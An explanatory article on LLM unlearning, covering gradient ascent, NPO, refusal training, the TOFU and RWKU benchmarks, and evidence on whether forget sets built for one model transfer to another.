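# What different language models memorise about the same person, and whether unlearning data must be rebuilt for each model

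## Memorised facts, unlearning and the parts of a forget set

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing something a trained model has learned. Developers of large language models need these methods because the models pick up facts about people from huge amounts of text scraped from the web. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a "right to be forgotten", but retraining a large model from scratch for every such request would cost far too much. Most unlearning methods therefore fine-tune the existing model (train it a little further) on examples of what it should stop producing.

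A private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article might want a company's chatbots to stop answering questions about her. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had this case in mind when they built *TOFU*, which became a standard benchmark for unlearning. The company probably runs several models of different ages and sizes, perhaps including one adapted from another developer's open release. Her request may contain little more than her name, from which somebody has to produce a forget set, the training examples that specify what an unlearning method should remove. The models may not all have memorised the same things about her. Transfer here means using a forget set built for one model to unlearn the same person in another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, suggest regenerating the material for each target model instead. Whether that is necessary depends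 on what "memorised" means and on which part of the forget set is in question.

### Recited text, known facts and spoken facts

In the strictest sense, a model has memorised a text when it can reproduce it word for word. *FictionalQA* (2025) tests for this verbatim memorisation in the usual way, by giving the model the first half of a training passage and checking whether it generates the second. Some definitions also depend on how rare the text is in the training data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists "k-eidetic" memorisation, where the model can reproduce a string that occurs in at most k training examples.

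In factual memorisation, a model retains the content but not necessarily the wording, so the test is to ask it questions about facts that appeared in its training data only inside documents. Terminology varies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reserves "memorisation" for remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and uses "knowledge" for knowing that Paris is the capital.

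For a removal request, the facts a model knows matter more than the text it can recite. A woman who wants her birthplace removed gains little if the model can no longer recite her Wikipedia article but can still say where she was born. According to *FictionalQA*, models very often learn a fact without memorising verbatim any document that contains it, so two models that recite nothing about her could still know a good deal about her, and could know different things. Tracing the facts to their sources is hardly practical either. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RWKU* that one fact may come from many training documents, and that outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most open models.

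A model can also store more facts than its outputs show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this gap on about 1,700 questions with a single right answer, such as who a person's spouse is or who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models and defined knowledge as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. One kind of score used only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs. The other came from a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal states. Measured knowledge was higher with the internal score in all three models, by 40% on average, but the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.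 The classifier was trained on about 2,000 other questions, so its score measures what an outside tool can extract from a model, which may be more than the model itself can use.

Much larger models also fail to recall facts they have encoded. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the tested facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly and 11–12% with thinking enabled.

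This makes it harder to compare models by their answers. If one model names the woman's husband and another does not, the second may not have memorised the fact, or may have memorised it but not output it when asked. A forget set built from the second model's answers would omit the husband either way, but if the model has memorised the fact, a differently phrased question might still retrieve it.

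### How fine-tuning removes a fact

In the classical definition of unlearning, a model trained on a dataset D that has unlearned a subset F should be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained on D without F. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this. On their definition, a forget set is a list of documents, and the list would be the same for two models trained on the same corpus.

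When a request is about a person, nobody can list in advance everything that must be removed. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, distinguish the target set, which is everything a given model knows about the entity (person or thing) to be removed, from the forget set that somebody actually supplies. The problem of transfer arises because the target set is specific to one model and the forget set is a stand-in for it.

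Yoon and colleagues would call most work of this kind suppression, since it changes what a model outputs without guaranteeing that the training data's influence is gone. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a similar distinction between removal and suppression, and warns that blurring it creates confusion about legal compliance. However, *SoK* (2025) treats gradient ascent as the typical removal method, while Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression. Since the classification is not settled, it is more useful to look at what the methods compute.

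Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Ordinary training raises this probability for the training examples. Gradient ascent (GA) runs the process backwards on the forget set $F$, by minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The trouble is that this quantity has no floor. The logarithm can fall forever, so the training keeps pushing after the answer has become improbable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that GA used alone soon ruins the model, which ends up producing gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats each forget-set answer as a rejected output and compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, from before unlearning:

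$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the GA gradient multiplied, example by example, by the weight

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}},$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes much less likely than it was in the frozen copy. The setting β controls how soon this brake takes hold, and as β approaches 0 NPO turns back into GA. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that GA drifts away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, and NPO only with the logarithm of that number.

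Neither formula accounts for whether the model knew the fact before unlearning. At the first step of NPO the model and its frozen copy are identical, so W equals 1 for every example, familiar or not. GA pushes harder on unfamiliar facts. In the toy classifier that Zhang and colleagues use to explain the collapse, the push on the labelled answer is proportional to one minus that answer's current probability, so it starts near full strength for a very unlikely answer and near zero for an almost certain one. With a forget set borrowed from another model, much of the unlearning could therefore be directed at facts this model never knew. This follows from the algebra, but only experiments can show how much damage it does.

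Refusal training goes another way. It keeps the questions in the forget set, replaces each answer with some version of "I don't know", and then trains normally on the result together with a retain set R, a collection of examples the model should still handle well:

$$L_{\mathrm{IDK}} = L(R) + L(F_{\mathrm{IDK}}).$$

Maini and colleagues drew on 100 phrasings of the refusal. The old answer becomes less likely only because the refusal has taken its place.

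GA and NPO can also use a retain set, through an added term that rewards good performance on it or penalises departures from the original model's predictions. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of this term from 0 to 2, forgetting itself improved, but it got worse again as the weight rose towards 5. They conjecture that the retain examples preserve the general form of an answer while NPO removes the particular fact.

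General examples do not protect everything equally, though. In the TOFU experiments, forgetting some invented authors hurt the model's answers about other invented authors most, its answers about real authors less, and its general knowledge hardly at all. This is why researchers add a neighbour set, made of examples about closely related entities. In Jin and colleagues' example, a model that unlearns Stephen King should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Neighbours chosen for the target seem to help a little. When Li and colleagues replaced these with generic Wikipedia data, the score on neighbouring knowledge fell from 0.58 to 0.56 with one method and from 0.62 to 0.60 with another.

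### Four parts that may transfer separately

A developer who reuses a forget set is reusing four things. The list of facts, the wording of the examples and the response the model should learn all guide the removal, and together they make up the forget supervision. The fourth is the set of questions used afterwards to test whether the removal worked. The song in the table comes from an example by Li and colleagues.

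| Part | Example for Taylor Swift | How it could fail on a second model |
|---|---|---|
| List of facts | She released "Blank Space" in 2014 | The model never learned this, or knows other facts that the list omits |
| Wording | A question whose answer is her name, or a paragraph of biography | The model holds the fact but brings it out in response to other phrasings |
| Target response | Anything except the old answer, or "I don't know" | The model learns this response badly, or starts giving it everywhere |
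| Test questions | A sentence about her with a blank to fill in | The model could not answer before unlearning, so its failure afterwards proves nothing |

The four parts may not behave alike. The list of facts seems the most likely to need rebuilding for each model, since it depends directly on what a model has learned, and Ma and colleagues found that the share of the target set covered by the forget set strongly affects how well unlearning works. The target response "I don't know" contains no facts about anyone and has no obvious tie to a particular model. But some target responses are specific to a model by design. In one method that Jin and colleagues tested, the model learns to prefer a false biography that it wrote itself.

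The wording of a question is easy to overlook because it can change while the fact stays the same. Li and colleagues ask which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014 and compute the loss only on the answer, so training makes the model less likely to produce the singer's name. If the question instead asked what Taylor Swift released that year, training would make the song title less likely. A developer could plausibly keep the list and rewrite the questions, or do the reverse, so if somebody rebuilds everything for a new model and gets better results, the experiment cannot show which part needed rebuilding.

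### Two benchmarks and the score they share

Most of the relevant experiments use one of two benchmarks. One is RWKU, by Jin and colleagues, which targets 200 famous people chosen by the popularity of their Wikipedia pages. It supplies each target's name and the original model but no forget or retain corpus, so users must make their own training examples. It also includes 13,131 test questions about the targets, more than half of them adversarial (role play, hints, questions in other languages), and 11,379 about their neighbours. The benchmark keeps only questions that LLaMA3 8B could answer, so the test is fitted to that model.

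To build TOFU, by contrast, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because these people do not exist, the experimenters know the exact source of everything the model has learned about them, and they can train a comparison model that never saw the authors to be forgotten. RWKU has no such comparison model, which is why Yoon and colleagues regard it as a test of suppression. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the field's de facto testbed. TOFU's weakness is that models learn about the authors through fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues found that entities learned this way are more vulnerable to unlearning than those learned in pretraining, so a forget set that succeeds on TOFU may have been tested on knowledge that is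 easier to remove.

Both benchmarks score answers with ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the reference answer share in the same order, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference. One TOFU reference reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", which is ten words. A model that wrongly ends this sentence in "Romance" matches eight of them and scores 0.8, while a model that correctly answers with only "Historical Fiction" scores 0.2.

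Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on TOFU questions before fine-tuning on the invented authors, presumably from echoing the questions and guessing, and 0.98 afterwards. Zero is therefore the wrong goal for unlearning, since a model that never knew the person would score above it, whereas blanket refusal can bring the score below that model's. Ma and colleagues found that the score can be a poor measure of what a model still knows. After refusal training on a target author's own 20 question-answer pairs, Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score on those questions fell from 0.98 to 0.01, but the model still gave the original answers a length-adjusted probability of 0.35. Gradient ascent on the same pairs left a much higher ROUGE score, 0.23, but a far lower probability, 0.0009.

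## What models say when asked openly about the same person

The easiest way to list facts for a forget set is free recall, in which a developer gives the target model the person's name, asks for everything it can generate about her and keeps the answers. Free recall needs no Wikipedia article or private documents, but the resulting list depends on the model. Li and colleagues compared such lists and, based on that comparison, advise regenerating forget sets for each model.

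### From a name to a memory graph

Their method, MAGE, starts from an anchor, which is a name or a one-line description of the person. It puts the same prompt to the model ten times, each time requesting five to ten short statements about the target. A program then extracts the entities from every response. "Entity" is a loose term here, since it covers dates and words like "american" as well as names. Each candidate $v$ gets a score equal to the share of responses that mention it:

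$$s(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big[v\in \mathrm{Entities}(y_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th response and $N=10$. In the experiments on RWKU's famous people, MAGE keeps candidates that score at least 0.2, so an item has to turn up in two of the ten responses.

Every item that passes becomes a new anchor. A second prompt names the target and the item and asks how they are related. Ten more responses go through the same extraction and threshold. On RWKU, the process stops two steps ("hops") from the target. Each person took 88 rounds of questioning on average, or close to 900 queries if every round used ten queries. TOFU's invented authors, about whom a model generates much less text, took about 14 rounds each, even with three hops allowed.

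The items form the nodes of a graph. An edge runs from anchor $u$ to item $v$ with the weight

$$w(u,v)=\frac{c(u,v)}{\sum_{v'}c(u,v')},$$

where $c(u,v)$ counts how often $v$ came up in responses about $u$. Suppose the responses about "Blank Space" mention the album *1989* eight times, a producer six times and an award twice. The three edges then weigh 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. To build the forget set, MAGE takes 200 random walks through the graph, following heavy edges more often but steering away from nodes it has already visited many times. For each pair of neighbouring nodes on a walk, the model writes a one-sentence statement and turns it into a question whose answer is the target's name. Items that a model mentions often therefore get more unlearning. Two models that list the same items with different frequencies would end up with different forget sets.

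Li and colleagues call $s(v)$ "memorization strength", but the name overstates what it measures. A response holds at most ten statements if the model follows the prompt, so a model that has memorised two hundred facts about Taylor Swift has to leave most of them out of any one answer. The score then depends on which facts the model tends to output as well as on which it has memorised.

### Three graphs of Taylor Swift

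Li and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-7b-chat, LLaMA-3-8b-instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4o about Taylor Swift, and describe the node overlap between the three graphs as low. The models share a few biographical details, most clearly her birth date (13 December 1989) and "american", though their strength differs between models. Only LLaMA-3 consistently gives "Taylor Alison Swift" as a close neighbour of the target. Li and colleagues think that training data and architecture probably explain the differences, and conclude that "forget supervision should be regenerated per target model to ensure effective unlearning".

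One singer and three models are limited evidence for that conclusion. Li and colleagues also compared only the graphs. They did not test one model's forget set on another, so the claim about effective unlearning is an inference from the content of the models' outputs.

The one differing node they name, "Taylor Alison Swift", is a weak example too, because it is the target's own full name. LLaMA-2 may well have memorised her middle name but not produced it, and a single direct question would show whether it has. The node would also make a poor forget example, because MAGE builds questions whose answer is the target, and a question about this node would have to contain most of its answer.

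Low overlap across the whole graph matters more than one missing name, but interpreting it requires knowing how much two graphs from the *same* model would overlap. The comparison includes no repeat run to measure this.

### How far one model differs from itself

Some of the answer follows from the threshold. Take a fact that a model mentions in any one response with probability 0.25, independently of the other responses. The chance that it comes up at least twice in ten is

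$$1-0.75^{10}-10\cdot 0.25\cdot 0.75^{9}\approx 0.76.$$

The fact enters the graph about three times out of four. If the graph is built twice in separate runs, the fact appears in both graphs 57% of the time and in at least one 94% of the time. The usual measure of overlap, Jaccard overlap, is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For facts of this kind it would be about 0.57/0.94, or 61%, even though both runs use the same model.

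The result depends heavily on how often a fact comes up. Facts that come up in half of all responses pass the threshold 99% of the time, and two runs would share 98% of those that appear in either. Facts that come up in a tenth of responses pass only 26% of the time, and two runs would share 15%. For a hypothetical celebrity with 10 facts at probability 0.5, 20 at 0.25 and 60 at 0.1, two graphs from one model would have an expected overlap of about 0.45. If three models behaved identically, a fact at probability 0.1 would appear in exactly one of their three graphs 43% of the time.

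These numbers cover only the first hop. The noise compounds at the second hop because an item that misses the threshold never becomes an anchor, so everything the model would have generated about it is also lost.

Chance does not explain "Taylor Alison Swift" very well, since LLaMA-3 gave it consistently and an item mentioned that often should appear in nearly every run. Chance could explain much of the low overlap elsewhere in the graph.

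Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran the missing baseline for a similar procedure. They used the GPTKB method, which prompts a model to list every fact it can about a starting entity as subject-predicate-object triples, such as (Hammurabi, ruled, Babylon). Named entities among the objects become the next subjects, and the process repeats until nothing new appears. They restricted it to narrow topics so that it could finish, and ran it ten times with GPT-4.1-mini on each of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40 index of German companies. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

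Even so, the entity lists from two runs on Babylon had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.33. The overlap was higher for the other two topics, at 0.41 and 0.51. For Babylon, Giordano and Razniewski also changed one element of the set-up at a time. The last column of the table gives the share of entities in one list that have a near-identical counterpart in the other, based on the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning).

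| What changed between runs | Jaccard overlap | Near-identical in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Starting entity | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Model | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Prompt language, with the lists translated into English | 0.06 | 28.1% |

Lists from two runs of the same model have an overlap of 0.33, and changing the model lowers this only to 0.27. Most of the mismatch between two models' lists therefore also appears between two runs of one model. The 0.27 may include some pairs of runs from the same model, since each model ran twice. If it averages all fifteen pairs of six runs, removing the three same-model pairs would lower it to about 0.255, which is a small change.

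The gap between models may be larger than this, because the model row covers only GPT-4.1-mini, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, whose runs ended by themselves. It leaves out the three models that behaved most differently, which had not finished after 96 hours. One of them, Llama 4 Scout, had produced 440,000 entities by then, most of them hallucinated. But the gap may also be smaller, because the three models in the row gave lists of very different lengths, from 737 entities to about 1,670. Even if the longer list contained every entity in the shorter one, their Jaccard overlap would be only about 0.44. Some of the drop could therefore come from one model listing more than another.

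The table also covers a topic rather than a single person, and these runs went some twenty steps deep where MAGE goes two, so noise had more room to build up. The nearest thing to a single person in the data is Hammurabi. Over the ten runs, GPT-4.1-mini gave between 14 and 40 facts about him, and the longest list contained everything in the shortest, so the two overlap by 14/40, or 0.35. If those lists had come from different models, they might easily have been taken as evidence that one had memorised much more about Hammurabi than the other.

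Runs agree more on well-known entities. In the Babylon lists, the overlap rose from 0.22 for entities with no Wikidata entry to 0.51 for the most popular quarter. Repeated runs may therefore agree less for the private person with one Wikipedia article, whose life mostly involves obscure names and places, than for Taylor Swift. Giordano and Razniewski improved agreement by grouping runs in threes and keeping only the entities that appeared in all three. When they compared one such group with another, the share of near-identical entities rose from 58% to 75%. Researchers could filter each model's answers about a person in the same way before comparing models, but this would take three times as many runs.

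### Different names for the same thing

The middle-name problem is common in this kind of data. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) added a step that merges different names for one entity while the extraction runs. Without it, "Allianz", "Allianz SE" and "Allianz Group" count as three companies. In runs on Babylon with Llama-3.3-70B, the step merged an average of 1,195 names into 662 entities. In a hand-checked sample, 78% of the merges into existing entities were correct. Most of the errors joined related things, such as the German word for "sun god" and the god Shamash.

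Giordano and colleagues attribute the low exact-match overlap between runs to such name variants, but the earlier data suggest that variants account for only part of it. For two lists of equal length, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33 means that about half of each list appears in the other. Counting near-identical meanings as matches raises this share from 50% to 58%. In one pair of runs that Giordano and Razniewski examined, 1,060 entities in the first run had no exact match in the second, and only 152 of these had a near-identical counterpart. The similarity threshold was strict (0.95), so it probably missed some variants. But when they traced 20 of the unmatched entities by hand, the most common cause was that the second run had never reached the entity that led to the unmatched one in the first run.

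A difference in names may justify rewording the unlearning questions for the second model, but not replacing the list of facts.

### Different ways of asking

What a model openly recalls about a person also depends on how it is asked. Li and colleagues' results are stronger evidence for this than the Taylor Swift comparison is for a difference between models. They compared MAGE's forget sets for RWKU's famous people with those from other methods, including DirectQA and ELUDe. In DirectQA, the target model writes its own questions and answers about the person and keeps the pairs it can verify, while in ELUDe, GPT-4o writes the pairs from Wikipedia pages. The Jaccard overlap of the 50 most frequent entities was low across the methods. If forget sets for the same person differ this much when only the method changes, low overlap alone cannot show that two models have memorised different things.

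The methods agreed much better when the comparison took frequency into account. The cosine similarity between MAGE's entity frequencies and ELUDe's was 0.86, the highest of any method with ELUDe, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence that MAGE recovers roughly what the model has memorised. But two forget sets could score 0.86 while agreeing on a few prominent items and little else. If each mentions one shared entity 20 times and 49 others once, and they share no others, their Jaccard overlap is 1/99 but their cosine similarity is 400/449, or 0.89. The person's own name, which appears in nearly every question or answer, could account for much of the agreement unless the count leaves it out.

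TOFU's author profiles allow a cleaner check. One profile describes Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, born in Kuwait City in 1956 to a florist and a game developer. DirectQA recovered the birthplace and both parents' jobs (adding a third, accountant) but no birth year, award or book. MAGE recovered the birthplace, his Prix Goncourt and several of his books, gave both 1931 and 1956 as the birth year, and missed the parents' jobs. If these results had come from two models instead of two methods, the natural conclusion would have been that only one model had learned the parents' jobs.

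Some models list no facts about people even when they have probably memorised some. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked models for every fact they had about entities drawn from Wikipedia and checked the answers against a reference collection from Wikipedia and the web. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. It covered 13.5% of the reference facts about people and 39.6% of those about events. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that the model abstains deliberately, possibly as a side effect of safety training. Empty answers can also depend on reasoning effort, as Claude Opus 4.6 returned them for 90 of 500 entities at the lowest setting and 15 at the highest.

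A method like MAGE would produce a small graph or none from a model trained to say little about private individuals, the people most likely to request removal. A list borrowed from a model that gives more detail could work better in these cases, provided that the two models have memorised similar things.

### Comparisons on more entities

Larger comparisons find wide differences between models, but few measure whether two models give the same facts about the same person. The largest knowledge bases extracted from single models don't allow that comparison. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, extracted 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for $14,000, but Giordano and colleagues point out that each of the three extractions on this scale ran only once, with one model.

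In the main *Beyond Questions* experiment, 20 models answered the same open prompt about 500 entities. The share of reference facts they covered ranged from 5.6% for Gemma 3 4B to 34.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. These scores barely changed over five runs. The models may still have given different facts each time, since the Babylon lists also stayed close to the same length while two-thirds of the combined entities failed to match. The scores also don't measure overlap between models. Two models that each cover a quarter of the reference facts might cover the same quarter or none of the same facts.

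When asked about the Donald L. Conner House, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the architect, the address and the year of construction. Claude Opus 4.6 gave five facts but left out all three of these. GPT-5.4 named the wrong architect and put the house in the wrong place. Models make similar mistakes about people. One gave a birth date for Jerome Messam that was more than a year off. A self-built forget set would include such errors, and a second model is unlikely to need them removed unless it makes the same ones.

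In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B write encyclopedias from memory. Each model began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and then wrote articles on whatever its earlier ones linked to. Among the first 120,000 subjects from each model, 20,417 appeared in all three encyclopedias. This is 7.3% of the subjects covered by any model, or about one in six of each model's own. In smaller runs on a fixed topic, pairs of models had an average Jaccard overlap between 0.17 and 0.22.

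The Babylon study did not rule out noise, although Saeed and Razniewski rely on it to conclude that the 7.3% reflects a real divergence in knowledge. It found that changing the starting entity adds no variation beyond what repeated runs already show, and repeated runs overlapped by only 0.33. The figures of 0.17 to 0.22 are lower than that, so there may well be a real difference between the models, but it is a good deal smaller than the figures alone would suggest. These figures also measure which subjects a model writes about, not the facts it gives about each one.

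*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper on the public website, compares the three encyclopedias' articles on one subject, the Association for Computational Linguistics. All three articles give 1962 as the founding year, but they have different sections and different fields in the summary box. GPT-5-mini's box, for instance, includes the headquarters and the region served, while the other two boxes are shorter or labelled differently.

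Comparing biographies would be the most direct test of whether models choose the same facts about a person. *FActScore* (2023) split machine-written biographies of 183 people into single facts, and the three systems it studied averaged 26.3, 34.7 and 40.8 facts per response. It checked each fact against Wikipedia, which measures accuracy but not overlap between systems. One of the three also used a search engine, so its biographies did not come from memory alone. Differences in length limit the overlap, since a biography of 26 facts and one of 35 cannot have a Jaccard overlap above about 0.75.

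*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) covered far more people. It prompted 19 models with "Tell me about" followed by the name of each of 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how favourable it was to the person. Chinese models prompted in Chinese were less favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians than American models prompted in English. The ratings measure tone, so two models could state the same facts about a politician and still have different ratings. Both the model's origin and the language of the prompt mattered, which fits the last row of the Babylon table. A developer whose users write in several languages might therefore need more than one list even for a single model.

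### Where models converge

Other research finds similarities between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice benchmarks and found that they often pick the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. Two models with no publicly stated relation, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Agreement varied widely in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from 23%, about what chance would produce, to 100%.

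This is weaker evidence about recall than it seems, because a multiple-choice question supplies the candidates and one wrong option may be more tempting than the rest. Models that make the same errors can also know different things. On the Colombian questions, the best single model scored 90.5%, but at least one of the fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of them. Lucky guesses explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

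Answers to open-ended questions can converge too. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and found essentially two answers, a river and a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and 50 responses from each. The river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, followed by many rarer images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. They also found that the original study lacked a baseline much like the one missing from the Taylor Swift comparison. Jiang and colleagues had counted two responses as convergent when their similarity exceeded 0.8, but between 20% and 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas also exceeded that threshold. Some convergence remained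 after correcting for this, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

Metaphors are not memorised facts, but the pattern of one dominant answer and a long tail of rarer ones resembles the three graphs of Taylor Swift, which share a birth date and a nationality but differ in most other nodes. This pattern would also explain how models can seem uniform in one study and idiosyncratic in another. Measures that weight items by frequency mostly reflect the common core, while the Jaccard overlap counts a rarely mentioned item as much as a birth date. If models generally recall people this way, a list of core facts drawn from one model would probably suit the others. The case for regenerating the list for each model would then depend on the rarer facts, which are also where repeated runs of a single model agree least.

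## What models know when given the same questions and passages

A model may leave a fact out of an open answer but still produce it when asked directly. A fixed test gives every model the same questions or passages, so two models cannot score differently just because one wrote about a person's career and the other about their family. A direct question is also a stronger cue than an open prompt.

However, a fixed test covers only what its makers thought to ask. MUSE, an unlearning benchmark made from news articles and books, uses 100 questions to test whether a model has lost knowledge of those texts. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) broke the texts down into subject-relation-object facts and found that the questions covered 0.8% of the facts in the news articles and 7.1% of those in the books. Using a language model to write roughly four questions per fact, they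 found thousands of facts that models still held after unlearning and that MUSE had missed. A list of questions based on the woman's Wikipedia article would likewise miss anything a model had learned about her from a local newspaper.

### Questions filtered through one model

Jin and colleagues wanted RWKU to work for many models, so they first checked that its 200 famous people were widely known. They measured how well Phi-2, LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 had memorised Wikipedia descriptions of these people, using two scores. One was exact match, which counts how often a model that continues the text with its most likely words reproduces the next few words of the original. The other was negative log-likelihood, the model's average surprise at each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text of length $T$:

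$$\mathrm{NLL}(x)=-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

The comparison texts, scored the same way, were rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, pages too new to be in the training data, and passages from C4, a large web corpus used for training. In all three models, the descriptions of the famous people scored better than these texts.

All three models have memorised facts about these people, but average scores do not show whether they have memorised the same facts. The likelihood score is also a poor way to rank the models, because it is an average per token and models split text into tokens differently.

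The questions are a bigger problem for comparing models. GPT-4 wrote them from Wikipedia passages, and Jin and colleagues kept only those that LLaMA3 8B could answer, which biases the test against any other model. Suppose models A and B each know 60 of 100 facts about a singer, 40 of them in common. Keeping only the questions A can answer removes the 20 facts that only B knows. A then scores 100% on the remaining 60 questions and B scores 67%, although both know the same number of facts.

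If a developer unlearns the singer in B with a forget set built from A, the forget set omits those 20 facts too, and the test cannot detect that B still knows them. A borrowed forget set could therefore seem more effective on RWKU than it is. Jin and colleagues ran their unlearning experiments on Phi-3 as well as LLaMA3, but their Phi-3 results do not cover facts that Phi-3 knows and LLaMA3 does not.

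### Recited songs and books

Comparisons of recited text have no such filter, because the text supplies its own answers. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, compared six models on 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 and 50 books, a collection they call CleanSlate. They moved a window along each text ten characters at a time. At every position, the first 100 characters were the prompt $x$ and the next 100 were the target $z$. The probability that a model reproduces the target exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

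$$p_z=\prod_{t}p(z_t\mid x,z_{<t}).$$

A window counts as extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.001, or about one success in a thousand attempts.

For each model, Jha and colleagues drew a forget pool of up to 50 works from those in which at least 5% of the windows were extractable. Everything else went into the retain pool, about four million windows. Since each model has its own forget pool, the retain pools do not contain exactly the same text. Combining the two pools removes this difference and gives 4,008,326 windows for every model. The last column of the table gives the share of questions about the works' content that each model answered correctly in at least one of five attempts.

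| Model | Extractable windows, retain pool | Extractable windows, both pools | Content questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 2,108 | 2,690 | 27.3% |
| Nemotron-9B | 3,082 | 3,729 | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3,297 | 4,052 | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,130 | 11,729 | 25.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14,501 | 16,711 | 30.6% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 17,280 | 22,845 | 35.1% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B are close in size, but Llama has more than four times as many extractable windows (11,729 versus 2,690). Even if Llama could reproduce every window that Olmo-3-7B can, their Jaccard overlap would be only 0.23. Jha and colleagues also note that the extractable windows differ between models, so a verse that one model can reproduce may fall below the threshold in another.

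This is verbatim text, though, not facts about people, and Jha and colleagues say that CleanSlate does not cover unlearning entities or facts. The last column suggests that the difference in recitation does not carry over to facts, since Llama answered slightly fewer questions than Olmo-3-7B. Qwen3-8B recites little but came second on the questions, which ask, for example, where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. The choice of questions may have raised its score. Jha and colleagues kept a question only if Qwen3.5-9B or a Llama 3 model could answer it. This is a milder version of RWKU's filter and could favour related models, though any such advantage did not help Llama-3.1-8B much.

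The threshold of 0.001 comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which used targets of 50 tokens. To reach 0.001 over 50 tokens, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on (geometric) average. A target of 100 characters is about 25 tokens of English, so 76% is enough. Cooper and colleagues tried the 50-token test on books published after the models' training and extracted nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations. With the shorter targets, more text that the models haven't seen passes the threshold. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-32B both gave high probabilities to parts of "Drive", a song by The Weeknd that came out after their training, because the chorus repeats itself.

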